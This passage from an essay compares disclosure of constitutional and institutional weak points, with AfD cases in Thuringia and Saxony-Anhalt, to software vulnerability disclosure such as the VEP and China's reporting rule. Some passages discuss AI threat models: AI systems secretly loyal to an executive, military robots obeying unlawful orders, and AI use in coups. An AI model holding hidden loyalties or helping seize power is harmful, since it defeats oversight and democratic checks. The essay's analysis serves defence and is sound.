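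The AfD didn't get the office and delayed the vote by only two days, but it may still have benefited. Before the election, Blätter's *Von der Opposition zur Obstruktion* had argued that a populist party gains from bringing parliament to a standstill because it can present this as proof that the system is broken. Steinbeis reports that after the ruling the AfD called the constitutional court biased and corrupt.

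That court comes first on the April paper's list. It could settle the dispute in a day because earlier parliaments had elected a full bench of judges. One judge's term was due to end in 2026 and all the others' in 2029, and the AfD now has enough seats to block their successors. The existing statute lets judges stay on for a while after their terms end, but not past the age limit.

The list was not complete either. Two chapters in Zillessen's collection discuss how Thuringia can go on appointing ordinary judges if the parliament is deadlocked over the selection committee, a problem outside the list's seven fields. The list did include the question of what "most votes" means in the third round of voting for premier, but this hasn't mattered so far because the parliament elected the CDU's Mario Voigt in the first round in December 2024.

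### From an essay in 2019 to a constitutional amendment in 2024

Steinbeis had used the same method before on a larger institution. His 2019 essay "Ein Volkskanzler" ("A People's Chancellor") imagined a populist chancellor who takes over the German state by lawful means. One of the chancellor's opportunities was a real, easily checked weakness in the Basic Law, Germany's constitution. The Basic Law protected the existence of the Federal Constitutional Court but left much of its structure, including the number of judges and their terms, to an ordinary statute. A government with a simple majority in the Bundestag, the federal parliament, could have changed these rules to suit itself. Poland's governing party had begun taking control of that country's constitutional court soon after winning the 2015 election.

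The repair took more than five years. It became urgent in November 2024, when the governing coalition collapsed and an early election was likely to give opponents of reform more seats. Steinbeis gave evidence to the Bundestag's legal affairs committee on 13 November. On 19 December the Bundestag passed the amendments against the AfD's votes, and the second chamber approved them the next day.

The Basic Law now fixes two panels of eight judges and a single term of twelve years, and judges stay in office until their successors are elected. If one chamber of parliament fails to fill a vacancy, the law may let the other chamber do it. The four political groups that had sponsored the bill acted shortly before losing their two-thirds majority. After the election of February 2025, they had 413 of 630 seats, seven short of the threshold.

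One part of the gap is still open. Electing a judge takes a two-thirds majority, but this requirement remains in the ordinary statute, where a simple majority could lower it. Many lawyers wanted to move it into the Basic Law. Opponents argued that a party with a third of the seats could then block appointments, and nobody could change the rule without that party's votes. Beck and colleagues had found the same dilemma in Thuringia, where the two-thirds rule is in the constitution. The rule keeps any one camp from filling the court with its own people, but it also lets a minority leave seats empty.

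It is hard to say how much credit the publications deserve. Sabine Leutheusser-Schnarrenberger, a former federal justice minister, writes that members of the Bundestag drew on the Thuringia Project's expertise during the reform, but she does so in the foreword to Zillessen's collection, which is the project's own book. Politicians could also see for themselves what had happened in Poland. The essay probably helped to show that Germany had the same weakness, but nobody repaired it for several years.

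### Saxony-Anhalt changes its rules

Saxony-Anhalt, which borders Thuringia, was due to vote on 6 September 2026, and this time the other parties acted before the election. In March, the CDU, the Left, the Social Democrats, the liberal FDP and the Greens introduced a joint bill. It aimed to keep the state's institutions able to work as politics becomes more fragmented and polarised, according to a summary by the state parliament, the Landtag von Sachsen-Anhalt (2026). On 24 April all five parties voted for it and the AfD did not, according to Brussels Signal's *German Conservatives team up with hard left to change Saxony-Anhalt constitution* (2026).

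Three of the seven fields in the Thuringian paper reappeared in another state's reform two years later, 135 days before the election. Mehr Demokratie (2026), an association that campaigns for more direct democracy, lists protections for the election of the speaker and for the agency for civic education, and says that fear of a blockade in electing constitutional judges motivated the reform. Its *Stellungnahme Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Parlamentsreform 2026* (2026) compares the bill with the federal amendments of 2024.

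The same idea failed in Mecklenburg-Vorpommern, on the Baltic coast, where the Social Democrats, the Left and the Greens wanted to prevent a blockade in the election of constitutional judges. The Humanistische Union, a civil rights organisation, reports that their amendment missed the required majority because the CDU and the AfD opposed it. The CDU had supported the change in the other state, where the warning was the same.

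Meanwhile, lawyers kept publishing possible weak points in Saxony-Anhalt, and some turned out to be harmless. One worry was that the AfD could unsettle the other parties by forcing the new parliament to meet almost immediately after the election. Böttner (2026), in *Zwangloses Konstituieren*, found that this would change little. Even if a single group had the right to demand an early session, the speaker would only have to call it without undue delay, which doesn't mean immediately. Böttner was checking a doubtful report, as curl's maintainers do, but in public.

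### The AfD wins anyway

The AfD won 39 of the 83 seats. The BSW won five, and the CDU, the Left, the Social Democrats and the Greens together had 39, according to *Alle da?* (Richter, 2026). Those four parties could match the AfD only if nearly all their members turned up.

On 6 October the new parliament elected Tobias Rausch, the first AfD politician to become speaker of a German state parliament. He received 48 votes in a secret ballot. The BSW had said it would support him, but *Autoritäre Stellschrauben* (Friedrich and Richter, 2026) points out that at least four of his votes must have come from the other parties. Friedrich and Richter don't think a speaker alone can make a parliament authoritarian, but they warn that one who runs it in his party's interest and abuses his powers can contribute to making it so.

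The April reform made it harder for the largest party to get the post by obstruction. Rausch got it because a majority voted for him, which the reform did not address and was not meant to.

The rules for electing the premier were also disputed. In Saxony-Anhalt, a candidate needs a majority of all members, 42 votes, in the first two rounds, but a relative majority may be enough in a third. Three days before the state election, Böttner (2026) argued in *Ja, Nein, vielleicht?* that a ballot paper with several names must also offer a "No", because otherwise members can't vote against all the candidates. Parliaments had left this option out in earlier third rounds. The Greens then took up the issue in *Auch ein Nein muss zählen* (Landtagsfraktion BÜNDNIS 90/DIE GRÜNEN Sachsen-Anhalt), which presents it as a matter of democratic principle and members' constitutional rights.

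*Um AFD-Siegmund zu verhindern* (Kern, 2026) reports that the Greens won in court on 7 December, the day before the vote. That was 95 days after Böttner's article, so this repair missed Project Zero's 90-day deadline by five days, though nobody planned the timing. A party with an interest in the result brought the case, and the court had to decide before the vote made the question urgent.

The parliament never needed the new ballot paper. The AfD's Ulrich Siegmund narrowly failed in the first round on 8 December and won in the second with 44 votes, according to ZDFheute's *AfD-Politiker Siegmund im zweiten Wahlgang zum Ministerpräsidenten von Sachsen-Anhalt gewählt* (2026). The AfD and the BSW together have 44 seats, but the ballot was secret, so the votes may have come from elsewhere. Because more than half of all members voted for him, Siegmund would also have won a third round, whatever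 the ballot paper looked like. Rausch swore him in. Members of the Left, the Greens and the Social Democrats had already walked out, Deutschlandfunk's *Newsblog zur Ministerpräsidentenwahl in Sachsen-Anhalt* (2026) reports.

Siegmund is the first AfD politician to lead a German state. The Thuringia Project's scenarios for a party in government could not be tested in Thuringia, but they now apply to the government of a neighboring state. They will not transfer exactly, because the premier's powers differ somewhat between the two constitutions.

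### Are the repairs partisan?

Siegmund accused the other parties of "ganging up" on the AfD when they passed the April reform. He had a point about the timing. German parliaments have usually let the largest group provide the speaker, and in Thuringia the other parties dropped that custom as soon as the AfD became the largest group. In Saxony-Anhalt, they changed the rules a few months before an election in which they expected the AfD to do well.

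Janos Richter, a lawyer who worked on the Thuringia Project, gave the opposing view in an interview with Jakob (2026), *Jurist zur Wahl in Sachsen-Anhalt*. He said the purpose of such a reform is to keep institutions able to make democratically legitimate decisions, and that it should not be used to organise or prevent a particular political result. The AfD won both the speaker's post and the premiership in Saxony-Anhalt under the new rules, which supports his view.

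That doesn't fully answer Siegmund. The new rules let smaller groups combine against the largest, and the parties that passed them knew which group that would probably be. But the rules treat all parties alike, so the AfD could one day use them in the same way against a large CDU. A better test of fairness is whether the parties would have accepted the reform without knowing who would come first. That would have been easier to show if they had passed it ten years earlier, when the AfD was small, but hardly anyone thought it necessary then.

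### Is the danger overstated?

Many people the team spoke to at first doubted that the lessons of Hungary and Poland applied to Germany. Zillessen recalls hearing that such things would not happen in a stable democracy with Germany's history. Günter Krings, a lawyer and deputy leader of the conservative group in the Bundestag, did not expect an AfD government to remake Saxony-Anhalt illegally. In osna.fm's *CDU and SPD Warn AfD Against Constitutional Breach in Saxony-Anhalt*, he says such a government could not enforce policies that violate the federal legal order. As a last resort, he points to federal compulsion, the federal government's never-used power under the Basic Law to make a state meet its legal duties.

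Krings is probably right about open law-breaking, because federal courts, laws and money limit what a state premier can do. But Beck and colleagues were mainly concerned with a party that stays within the law. A premier who replaces the head of the police with a loyal official, without giving reasons, breaks no rule that the federal government could enforce. The two sides disagree mainly about how much damage a party can do while obeying the law.

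The Thuringian session partly supports both views. The predicted abuse happened, so the people who had said it would not happen there were wrong. But it failed after two days because a court ruled quickly and Treutler complied. In Saxony-Anhalt, an AfD government had only just taken office on 8 December 2026, so there is no record yet for judging the more serious scenarios.

### What hardening costs

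Another objection is that a democracy with no gaps left would be less open. Leutheusser-Schnarrenberger partly agrees, writing in her foreword that a constitution has to be open to make freedom possible and that radical parties can abuse this openness. If so, some of the weaknesses result from the openness that freedom requires, and a legislature can't remove them all without losing some freedom.

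Some of the seven proposals also have drawbacks. A premier who can't replace the head of the police would have to keep one who resists a reform that voters wanted. An open ballot for the premier would have prevented the trick of February 2020, but it would also let party leaders see which of their own members had disobeyed them. A ban on consultative referendums would stop governments from using them for propaganda, but it would also stop a well-meaning government from asking people what they think. Beck and colleagues respond that such votes are campaign tools rather than direct democracy, and their proposal would not affect citizens' right to start a referendum themselves.

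In Poland, the party that had taken control of the constitutional court lost power in 2023, and its successors then faced a hostile court that they could not easily change. The long terms and high majorities that help an independent court survive a bad government would also help a captured court resist a good one. This is a reason to write such rules while the court is still independent, as Germany did, and to be careful about how many of them an ordinary majority cannot change.

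Nobody in the project seems to believe that legal changes alone can save democracy, and Beck and colleagues say so explicitly. The Amadeu Antonio Stiftung (2026), a foundation that works against right-wing extremism, published its own scenario for Saxony-Anhalt in May 2026, arguing that democracies fail mainly when democrats stop objecting. At least four members from outside the AfD and the BSW voted for Rausch, and no reform could sensibly take away their freedom to do so.

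### Did the AfD learn anything from the project?

The AfD had the opportunity to learn from it. Its members sat in the parliament where the team presented the April paper. In November 2023 *Der Spiegel* had already printed an article by Jelena von Achenbach and Steinbeis on how an AfD takeover could begin earlier than many people thought. Ten months after that article, an AfD chairman did roughly what the researchers had predicted.

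But a correct prediction isn't evidence that anyone followed it. Treutler needed to know that he would chair the session, that the rules let his party make the nomination, and that a vote on changing those rules would hurt the party. A member of parliament could learn all of this from the rules of procedure. The researchers and the AfD were reading the same text, and both knew that the other parties would not elect an AfD speaker. This is a simple case of rediscovery, and it supports Steinbeis's remark that points of attack are often obvious.

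The party's earlier conduct supports the same conclusion. Its manoeuvre in the February 2020 election of the premier took more planning than anything Treutler did, and came more than three years before the project began. In November 2022, Björn Höcke, who leads the AfD in Thuringia, publicly named Viktor Orbán as a model statesman. Anyone who wanted to learn how to weaken a court or a public broadcaster by lawful means could study Orbán's Hungary directly.

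The project may still have helped the AfD in less visible ways. A list of seven weak fields saves time even for a reader who could have found each of them alone, and the sections on senior appointments and broadcasting treaties are more useful to a party in government than to one in opposition. If Siegmund's government uses these powers early, that would be weak evidence that it had learned from the project, because governments elsewhere have targeted the same areas without Verfassungsblog's help. The evidence would be stronger if the government used an obscure provision that only the project had written about.

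There is more evidence about the other parties, but it is mixed. In Thuringia, publication did not lead to a repair in time, although the CDU and the BSW came to the session with a motion and the CDU was ready to go to court. In Saxony-Anhalt, the parties repaired the same kind of weakness more than four months ahead. By then they had watched the Thuringian session, and seeing the abuse happen may have persuaded them more than reading about it. Still, because the analysis and draft wording had already been published, they were available when the parties wanted them.

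An embargo would have achieved little. The rule on the speaker was public, and the parliament couldn't have debated a change to it without the AfD present. Two of the six conditions under which disclosure works well for software were missing, because the rule's owner didn't want the flaw gone and publication couldn't embarrass it into acting. With the Electoral Count Act, Eastman's emails later showed which articles he had read and how he used them. Nobody has published anything similar from the AfD, so it isn't known whether its politicians studied the project's work before September 2024.

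## What if the body that must repair the weakness wants to use it?

The researchers in Thuringia could present their list of weaknesses in front of the AfD because the other parties still had the votes to act on it. If the AfD had held a majority, it would mainly have learned from the list how to escape the limits on its power. A disclosure deadline doesn't solve this, because an owner who wants to use a weakness will gladly accept ninety days of secrecy.

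Software security has milder versions of this conflict of interest. Some companies would rather silence someone who finds a flaw than admit a mistake or pay for a repair. Governments have a deeper conflict because their intelligence services break into computers through the same kinds of flaws that other officials are trying to get fixed.

### How the United States decides whether to keep a flaw

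When an American agency discovers a flaw in Windows, it can tell Microsoft or use the flaw to spy. Since 2010 the government has had a procedure for making this choice, called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), where "equities" means the interests that different agencies have in the outcome. The government isn't strictly the owner, because it can't patch Windows, but it decides whether Microsoft hears about the flaw and may gain by keeping quiet.

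Officials kept the VEP secret until 2014. Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* recounts that they revealed it while denying a news story about Heartbleed, a severe flaw in widely used encryption software. The story alleged that the National Security Agency (NSA), the main American agency for electronic spying, had exploited the flaw for at least two years.

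*To Disclose, or Not to Disclose, That Is the Question* (Polley, 2022) lists ten departments and agencies with permanent seats on the review board: State, Treasury, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Defense, Commerce, the White House budget office, the CIA and the office of the Director of National Intelligence. The NSA, part of the Defense Department, acts as secretariat, and a White House official directs the process.

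An agency that finds a flaw sends it to the secretariat with a recommendation. The secretariat has one business day to tell the other members, who then have five to claim an interest and say whether they agree. If they disagree, the agencies' experts have seven business days to settle the matter. After that the board decides, by a vote if necessary, and an agency on the losing side can appeal to the National Security Council's committees. After a decision to disclose, the agency has seven business days to inform the vendor. If the board withholds a flaw, it must reconsider every year, and it must meet within one business day if an agency finds someone else exploiting the flaw.

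The board weighs four groups of interests. For defence, members estimate how many people rely on the product, how likely an attacker is to learn of the flaw, how much damage an attack could do and how many users would install a patch. For intelligence, police and military operations, they ask what the flaw would yield and whether another method would work as well. They also consider the government's relations with industry and with allies, which the charter covers in much less detail. The White House's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* makes disclosure the default unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw. The board can also choose a middle option, such as limiting how agencies use the flaw or telling some organisations how to protect themselves without revealing it.

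Rob Joyce, who directed the Vulnerabilities Equities Process when the government published its revised charter in 2017, had previously run the NSA's main hacking unit. In the White House's *Improving and Making the Vulnerability Equities Process Transparent is the Right Thing*, he argued that disclosing every flaw would amount to unilateral disarmament. He said rival governments would keep collecting flaws, and American disclosures would probably not fix the ones those rivals were using. He also said he knew of no country that disclosed every flaw it found.

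The second part of that argument depends on a low rate of rediscovery. If AI systems lead different searchers to the same flaws, a flaw that an American agency keeps secret is more likely to be known to a foreign service, which could use it against Americans. In *After the Flood* (2026), Michael Daniel, who was President Obama's cybersecurity adviser, and Jason Healey argue that the AI-driven flood of new flaws requires changes to the process.

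An agency can also lose control of a flaw it keeps secret. In 2017 criminals and spies obtained hacking tools stolen from the NSA, and the WannaCry attack used one of them to lock computers around the world. Microsoft had published a patch two months before, but many users had not installed it. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared the theft to someone stealing Tomahawk missiles from the American military.

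### What the critics of the process object to

Most of the critics' complaints concern who takes part. Polley reports that many thought the board drew too heavily on intelligence and law enforcement and lacked elected politicians, companies and a consumer protection agency. Polley's interviews with experts and people close to the process also suggested that members' views on disclosure depend on which agency they come from. The interviewees still favoured leaving the NSA in charge of the secretariat, although outside critics had called that arrangement a conflict of interest.

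Some flaws never reach the board because agencies may leave out those they bought under a non-disclosure agreement or received from a foreign partner. The 2017 charter also exempts some "sensitive operations". A seller who wants to sell the same flaw to several customers has a reason to insist on a non-disclosure agreement, so that exemption may cover some of the most widely shared flaws.

Most of the process also lacks legal force, because Congress has written only a reporting duty into law. A president can change the rest, although the administration has to notify the congressional intelligence committees. By Daniel's own account, agencies didn't properly follow the procedure between 2010 and 2013. The NSA reviewed its own discoveries, but the other agencies didn't get the say that the charter gave them.

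The first figures became public as the Biden administration was ending. According to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, the government disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal 2023. Twenty-nine were new submissions, and the board had considered the other ten in earlier years. The intelligence agencies don't know how many of the 39 flaws vendors patched, because they don't collect that information.

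Officials have long said that they disclose more than 90% of the flaws that go through review. If that rate held for the new submissions of 2023, the board withheld about three. Outsiders can't check this because the appendix doesn't give the number withheld, and the rate excludes flaws that are exempt from review. An aide to Senator Ron Wyden, who released the appendix, told Zero Day that the public can't see how often the agencies that attack computers outvote the agencies that defend them.

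The VEP's most useful features for institutions are that it brings together agencies with opposed interests and makes disclosure the default. This can work for a flaw in Windows, because the Commerce Department may want Microsoft to fix it. But every member of the board answers to the president. If the weakness were in the rules that limit the president, their shared superior would have a conflict of interest, and adding more members wouldn't help.

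### China's 48-hour rule

China has gone further and requires early notice of flaws by law. Since September 2021, companies that supply network products in China have had to report any flaw in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning of it. The same rules generally forbid people who find flaws from publishing them before a fix exists, or from giving unpublished details to anyone abroad except the product's maker.

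A government could want such a rule for good reasons, such as warning hospitals and power companies early. The European Union has since introduced a 24-hour reporting duty for flaws that attackers are already exploiting. The Chinese rule also covers flaws that nobody has exploited yet, which makes the reports far more valuable to an attacker.

Several pieces of evidence suggest that Chinese intelligence benefits. Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso, writing for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, found in 2023 that the ministry passes the reports to the national emergency response centre, whose partners include the Beijing bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. Microsoft wrote in 2022 that Chinese groups were using a growing number of previously unknown flaws, and that the new rule was a likely reason. Before the rule existed, the security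 company Recorded Future had found that a vulnerability database run by the Ministry of State Security was slow to publish flaws that Chinese hackers were using.

None of this shows a particular flaw going from a company's mandatory report to a Chinese attack. Chinese groups were already skilled at finding flaws before 2021, and the increase Microsoft reported could have other causes. But intelligence officers seem to have access to the mandatory reports, and it would be surprising if they never used that access.

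The Chinese government has also shown that it expects finders to report flaws to it promptly. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free logging tool used in many programs, and privately told the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains it. He followed the usual practice of coordinated disclosure. A month later China's industry ministry suspended a cybersecurity partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company hadn't promptly told the ministry too.

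A similar rule for institutional vulnerabilities would be worse. If everyone who noticed a gap in the constitution had to report it only to the interior ministry, the government would have a private list of ways around the limits on its own power.

### Owners who took finders to court

Companies and public bodies have also tried to stop finders from publishing. In 2008 researchers at Radboud University in the Netherlands worked out how to copy the Mifare Classic, a chip used in transit cards and building passes around the world. They told the Dutch government and the manufacturer, NXP, in March and planned to publish in October. NXP asked a court in Arnhem to forbid publication. The judge refused in July, holding that freedom of expression protected the article and that any harm would come from the chip's defects, not from the researchers' description of them.

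That August the Boston transit authority sued three students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who were about to describe weaknesses in its fare cards at a hacker conference. The day before their talk, a judge ordered them not to speak. Ten days later a second judge let the order lapse, because the computer crime law the authority relied on probably didn't cover giving a talk. By then the conference had handed out the slides. The authority had also attached the students' confidential report to its complaint, which put the report in the public court record.

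Courts don't always side with the finder. In 2013 Volkswagen persuaded the High Court in London to block a paper on a chip that stops thieves from starting cars. Two of its three authors had worked on the Mifare research. The judge thought the risk of car theft outweighed the academics' interest in publishing everything, and was troubled by the source of some of their material. The paper appeared two years later with one sentence removed.

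Finders of institutional weaknesses would often have a stronger legal position, since an argument about published legal texts involves no trade secret and is political speech, which courts protect strongly. An employee who learns of a secret loyalty inside an AI company has much less protection, because the evidence probably belongs to the company. Defending against even a weak legal claim can take a lot of money and time. In 2025, during a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, OpenAI sent subpoenas to several non-profit groups that had criticised its plans to restructure. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was funding them, but some of the groups saw the subpoenas as an attempt to intimidate them.

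### The Pentagon and Bruce Blair's study

The best-known American case of an owner suppressing a report on an institution's weakness concerns nuclear weapons. Bruce Blair had been a nuclear missile launch officer in the early 1970s. From 1982 to 1985 he led a review of the nuclear command system for the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technical questions. He examined "nuclear decapitation", the possibility that a surprise Soviet strike could destroy the system before the president could order a response.

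The Defense Department checked the draft of Bruce Blair's study for secrets. It decided that the study was too sensitive for Congress, then seized and shredded every copy, according to the Princeton School of Public and International Affairs' *Bruce G. Blair, Acclaimed Expert on the Risks of Nuclear War, Dies* (2020). Time's *Dangerous Document* reported at the time that a senior officer had called the study "the single most dangerous document I have ever seen". The Pentagon had restricted it to the president and a few senior defence officials, so Blair could no longer read it, even though he had top-secret clearance.

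The accounts don't agree on everything. Time reported that an official burned the copies in an incinerator at the offices of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, but it also implied that at least one copy survived for the president to read. The National Security Archive (2019), a private group unconnected to the NSA that gets government records declassified, had been unable to find the study more than thirty years later. The claim that Blair could not read his own work comes from press reports from early 1986, but nobody seems to have disputed it.

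A broken chain of command did not benefit the Pentagon's own officials, so it would be wrong to conclude that the Pentagon wanted to use the weakness. It was also trying to repair it. A declassified 1981 review, published by the National Security Archive, had already found that the command system was very unlikely to get an order out in time during certain attacks. According to a summary by the Archive, fixing this was an important motive for the Reagan administration's improvements, which cost billions of dollars.

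The Pentagon also had an honest reason for secrecy, because precise details of the weakness could have helped Soviet planners. The Los Angeles Times' *Panic at the Pentagon* replied that the Soviets already knew, since Blair and others had published the same conclusion in less detail. Blair's book on the subject came out in 1985. But the newspaper hadn't read the study either, so it couldn't tell how much the extra detail would have helped an attacker. Its stronger argument was that, with the study locked away, citizens couldn't judge whether the defect was repairable or whether the money was going to the right repairs.

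Congress commissioned the study as a check on the executive but didn't get to read it. The draft went first to the Pentagon for review, so the Pentagon could use its classification power to keep it from legislators. If cleared members of both parties had received the draft on the same day as the Pentagon, the Pentagon could still have classified it but could not have quietly removed every copy.

### Attorneys general and OpenAI's restructuring

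Companies can have outside enforcers too. OpenAI began as a charity, and in December 2024 it announced a plan for its non-profit parent to give up control of the business. US state attorneys general supervise charities and can sue to stop a charity's assets from going to private owners. OpenAI was registered in Delaware and operated in California, so its directors and investors needed the attorneys general of both states not to object.

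This gave critics someone to report to. In April 2025 a group that included former OpenAI employees published an open letter asking the two attorneys general to keep the non-profit in charge. The group didn't need to keep the plan confidential, because OpenAI had already announced it. In May OpenAI said the non-profit would stay in control, and credited discussions with civic leaders and the attorneys general's offices.

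The restructuring went ahead on 28 October 2025, after Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, issued a formal statement of no objection and California's, Rob Bonta, signed an agreement with the company. Besides the non-profit's power over appointments and releases, the terms require the business's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits, when they decide on safety and security. OpenAI must also give notice of important changes to its governance.

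The attorneys general got a real change from an owner that had wanted something else, but not everything the critics had asked for. The restructuring removed the old limits on investors' returns. The same people can also sit on the boards of both the non-profit and the business, which makes it less likely that one will restrain the other.

The attorneys general had power over OpenAI because it began as a nonprofit. A developer that started as an ordinary company has no charitable assets for a state to protect. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which commits itself to a public purpose as well as profit, but under Delaware law only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce that commitment. Attorneys general are also politicians, and both states have an interest in keeping large companies. It helped that two attorneys general were involved, because OpenAI would have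 had to win over both.

### Reporting to several rivals at once

A software company usually has one security team, while an institution has parts that compete with each other. This competition slows repairs, but it also gives someone who finds a weakness more than one place to report it. Suppose a tester discovers that an army's robots obey the head of state's orders even when a court has ruled them illegal. The tester could proceed as follows.

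1. Work out who gains if the weakness stays. Here it is the head of state, and perhaps the head of state's party.
2. List everyone who could repair the weakness, block its use or force someone else to act. Then cross out anyone the head of state can dismiss or give orders to, unless someone outside the executive protects their job.
3. Choose at least two recipients who would lose if the other exploited the weakness. The government's and the opposition's senior members on the defence committee are an obvious pair.
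4. Send all of them the same report on the same day, and tell each one who else has it. A recipient who does nothing then knows that a rival can prove it.
5. Decide when to tell the conflicted owner. If only the defence ministry can switch off the faulty function, it has to know at once. If it isn't needed for the first repair, it can wait until the others have confirmed that they have the report.

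Deciding what happens if no recipient acts is part of designing a full procedure. The table shows what each kind of recipient can contribute.

| Recipient | What it can do | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Opposition legislators | Demand hearings, propose a law, speak publicly under legal protection | They may hope to use the weakness once they are in government |
| Courts | Order someone to stop, or strike down a rule | They can't act on a letter; somebody has to sue |
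| Inspectors general, who investigate agencies from within | Question staff and read secret records | A president may dismiss them |
| Regulators and attorneys general | Sue, fine or withhold approval | They need a law that covers the problem |
| A company's board | Dismiss an executive or halt a release | Directors often depend on the executive for information |
| Other companies | Test the product, refuse to supply it, warn customers | They may copy the technique or exaggerate the fault |

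The last row has some precedent. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models for dangerous behaviour and published the results. Competitors have the skill to check a claim about an AI system, and few legislators do.

Reporting a weakness to several recipients can reduce the chance that everyone ignores it. If, for illustration, each recipient has an even chance of ignoring the report and decides independently, four recipients will all ignore it only about 6% of the time. If one person controls all four, the chance goes back to one half, or higher if that person gains from the weakness.

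Forethought recommends something similar for information about powerful AI systems. It says developers who can't make this information public should share it with many of their own employees, executive officials, legislators from all major parties, expert bodies and independent auditors. Forethought also suggests that AI systems should alert independent outsiders if somebody asks for help with a coup. An AI system would then be a finder that reports to several recipients, although anyone who gave it a secret loyalty would presumably remove that feature.

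### When one faction controls every recipient

The method needs real rivals, and a leader who intends to take power has a reason to remove them. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about seventeen inspectors general in one evening. A federal judge ruled that September that the dismissals broke the law, which requires advance notice to Congress, but didn't reinstate the inspectors general. Anyone whose plan relied on one of those offices would have had to start again.

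In 2010, the Fidesz party won two-thirds of the seats in Hungary's parliament, enough to change the constitution without votes from other parties. Over the following years it also chose the chief prosecutor and the judges of the constitutional court. A Hungarian official who then privately reported a constitutional gap to parliament, the court and the prosecutor would have been reporting it each time to Fidesz or to people Fidesz had chosen.

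The remaining rivals may be outside the national government. In 2012 the European Commission took Hungary to the European Union's highest court over a sudden cut in judges' retirement age, and won. By then the government had replaced many of the judges, and some never got their old posts back. State governments, foreign customers and international courts can receive disclosures, but they usually act slowly and have power over only part of the problem.

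If no independent recipient exists, private reporting doesn't help, because it would inform the people most likely to use the weakness. The finder then has to choose between publishing and staying silent. Finders should therefore report early, while the opposition still has seats and the judges still come from more than one political camp. In Thuringia, for example, the other parties could go to a court that was still independent.

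### When secrecy law binds the finder

Blair would have risked prison if he had sent his study to rivals of his own choosing. People who work on military AI will face the same risk, and they are among those most likely to notice a dangerous command rule.

Some countries give insiders a lawful way to report concerns. American intelligence employees can take an urgent concern to an inspector general, who has two weeks to decide whether it is credible. The Director of National Intelligence then has a week to pass it to the intelligence committees in Congress. In August 2019 an official used this route to complain that President Trump had pressed Ukraine to investigate a political rival. The inspector general, Michael Atkinson, found the complaint credible, but the acting Director withheld it from Congress on the Justice Department's advice. Atkinson then told the committees that a complaint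 existed without revealing its contents. Under pressure from Congress and the press, the White House released the complaint about two weeks later.

The complaint concerned a president's conduct, not a flaw in the rules, but it is a good test of the method. One recipient tried to block the report but failed because another knew about it. Trump dismissed Atkinson the following April.

Britain's Official Secrets Act is stricter. It has no public-interest defence, as the House of Lords confirmed in 2002 in the case of David Shayler, a former intelligence officer who had given documents to a newspaper. The judges pointed out that he could have gone to certain officials or asked for permission to publish. Those officials belonged to the same government, although he could have challenged a refusal of permission in court.

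At companies, confidentiality agreements have a similar effect. A California law in force since January 2026 protects some employees of leading AI developers who report catastrophic risks to the authorities. But it defines catastrophic risk mostly in terms of mass casualties and very large financial losses, so an employee who found a system secretly loyal to the chief executive might not be protected.

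A finder bound by secrecy can still raise the general problem without revealing the secret. For example, the question "who decides whether an order to a robot is lawful?" contains no classified information, and if a legislator asks it in public, the ministry may look for the fault itself.

### When a recipient leaks

If each person again has a 2% chance of leaking the report, showing it to ten people in each of four bodies makes the chance of a leak more than 50%. Sending it to one named person in each body, with a request not to circulate it, lowers the chance to about 8%, but those four people may not be able to understand it without staff to help them.

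A leak to the press is often tolerable. It ends the embargo early, but everyone learns of the weakness at the same time and the owner comes under pressure to act. A leak is not tolerable if somebody could exploit the weakness the same day, such as a way to make robots in service obey an unlawful order. The finder should send the technical details of such a weakness only to the people who need them to repair it, and tell the other recipients what the weakness allows and who is working on it.

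A quiet leak to the conflicted owner is more dangerous. A member of the governing party may feel more loyalty to the president than to the committee, and could warn the president weeks before anyone starts a repair. Finders can't rule this out, so they should assume the owner will hear of the report soon after the first recipient does. The remaining recipients still help, because the owner then has to act while they are watching.

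### Would powerful people agree to be bound?

All this assumes that the rivals still have some power. Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of its proposed safeguards on the way to taking control, but it still expects the safeguards to reduce the danger considerably.

Some safeguards need more than one party's consent to remove. A government can't rewrite a supplier's terms of service by itself, and a developer that stopped sharing information with other powerful groups would provoke those groups to resist. Safeguards that impose little burden are also harder to attack, since a leader can't plausibly blame them for slowing the work down.

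Forethought also thinks that many people who would seize power are opportunists. They might attempt a coup if they found themselves with an obedient army, but would not spend years preparing one. This is plausible, and it is a strong argument against telling a conflicted owner first, because a private report could create the temptation that the safeguards exist to prevent.

Forethought's most general reply is that leaders have reason to accept limits now, while none of them knows who will be able to use the weakness. A president may lose the next election, and a chief executive may fall behind a competitor, so each has more to fear from rivals using the weakness than to gain from being able to use it themselves. This kind of uncertainty helped the two American parties agree on the 2022 electoral reform.

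The argument is weaker for someone who already has a large lead. The head of a company whose systems are a year ahead of everyone else's can make a good guess about who will benefit, and so can a president who controls the only large automated force. The argument also assumes that leaders take the danger seriously enough to bargain over it, which few have done in public.

Agreeing in advance works better for general rules than for specific flaws. Party leaders could agree today that the opposition will always have access to tests of military AI, because each party expects to be in opposition at some point. If a tester later finds that military robots obey unlawful orders, the report goes to members of both parties under a rule the president's own party accepted. The president could still try to cancel the rule, but opposition members would know about it and might have time to go to court.

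## Does publication help attackers or defenders more?

If someone who finds a weakness has no one safe to report it to, or those who receive the report do nothing, it matters whether publication would help defenders fix the weakness more than it would help attackers exploit it. Most of the theory on this question comes from computer security, counterterrorism and AI research, so it needs some adapting before it applies to a constitution or an army.

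### Open code and secret armies

Computer security experts often say that there is no security through obscurity, while a Second World War slogan was "loose lips sink ships." In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, Swire (2004) argued that either can be right, depending on the setting. He asked how much a disclosure would help attackers, by pointing out something they would have missed, and how much it would help defenders, by showing them how to fix it or by alerting more of them. The table uses his names for the four combinations, with institutional examples.

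| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Helps attackers little | Public domain: a president's right of veto | Open source: the loss of soldiers who could refuse an order |
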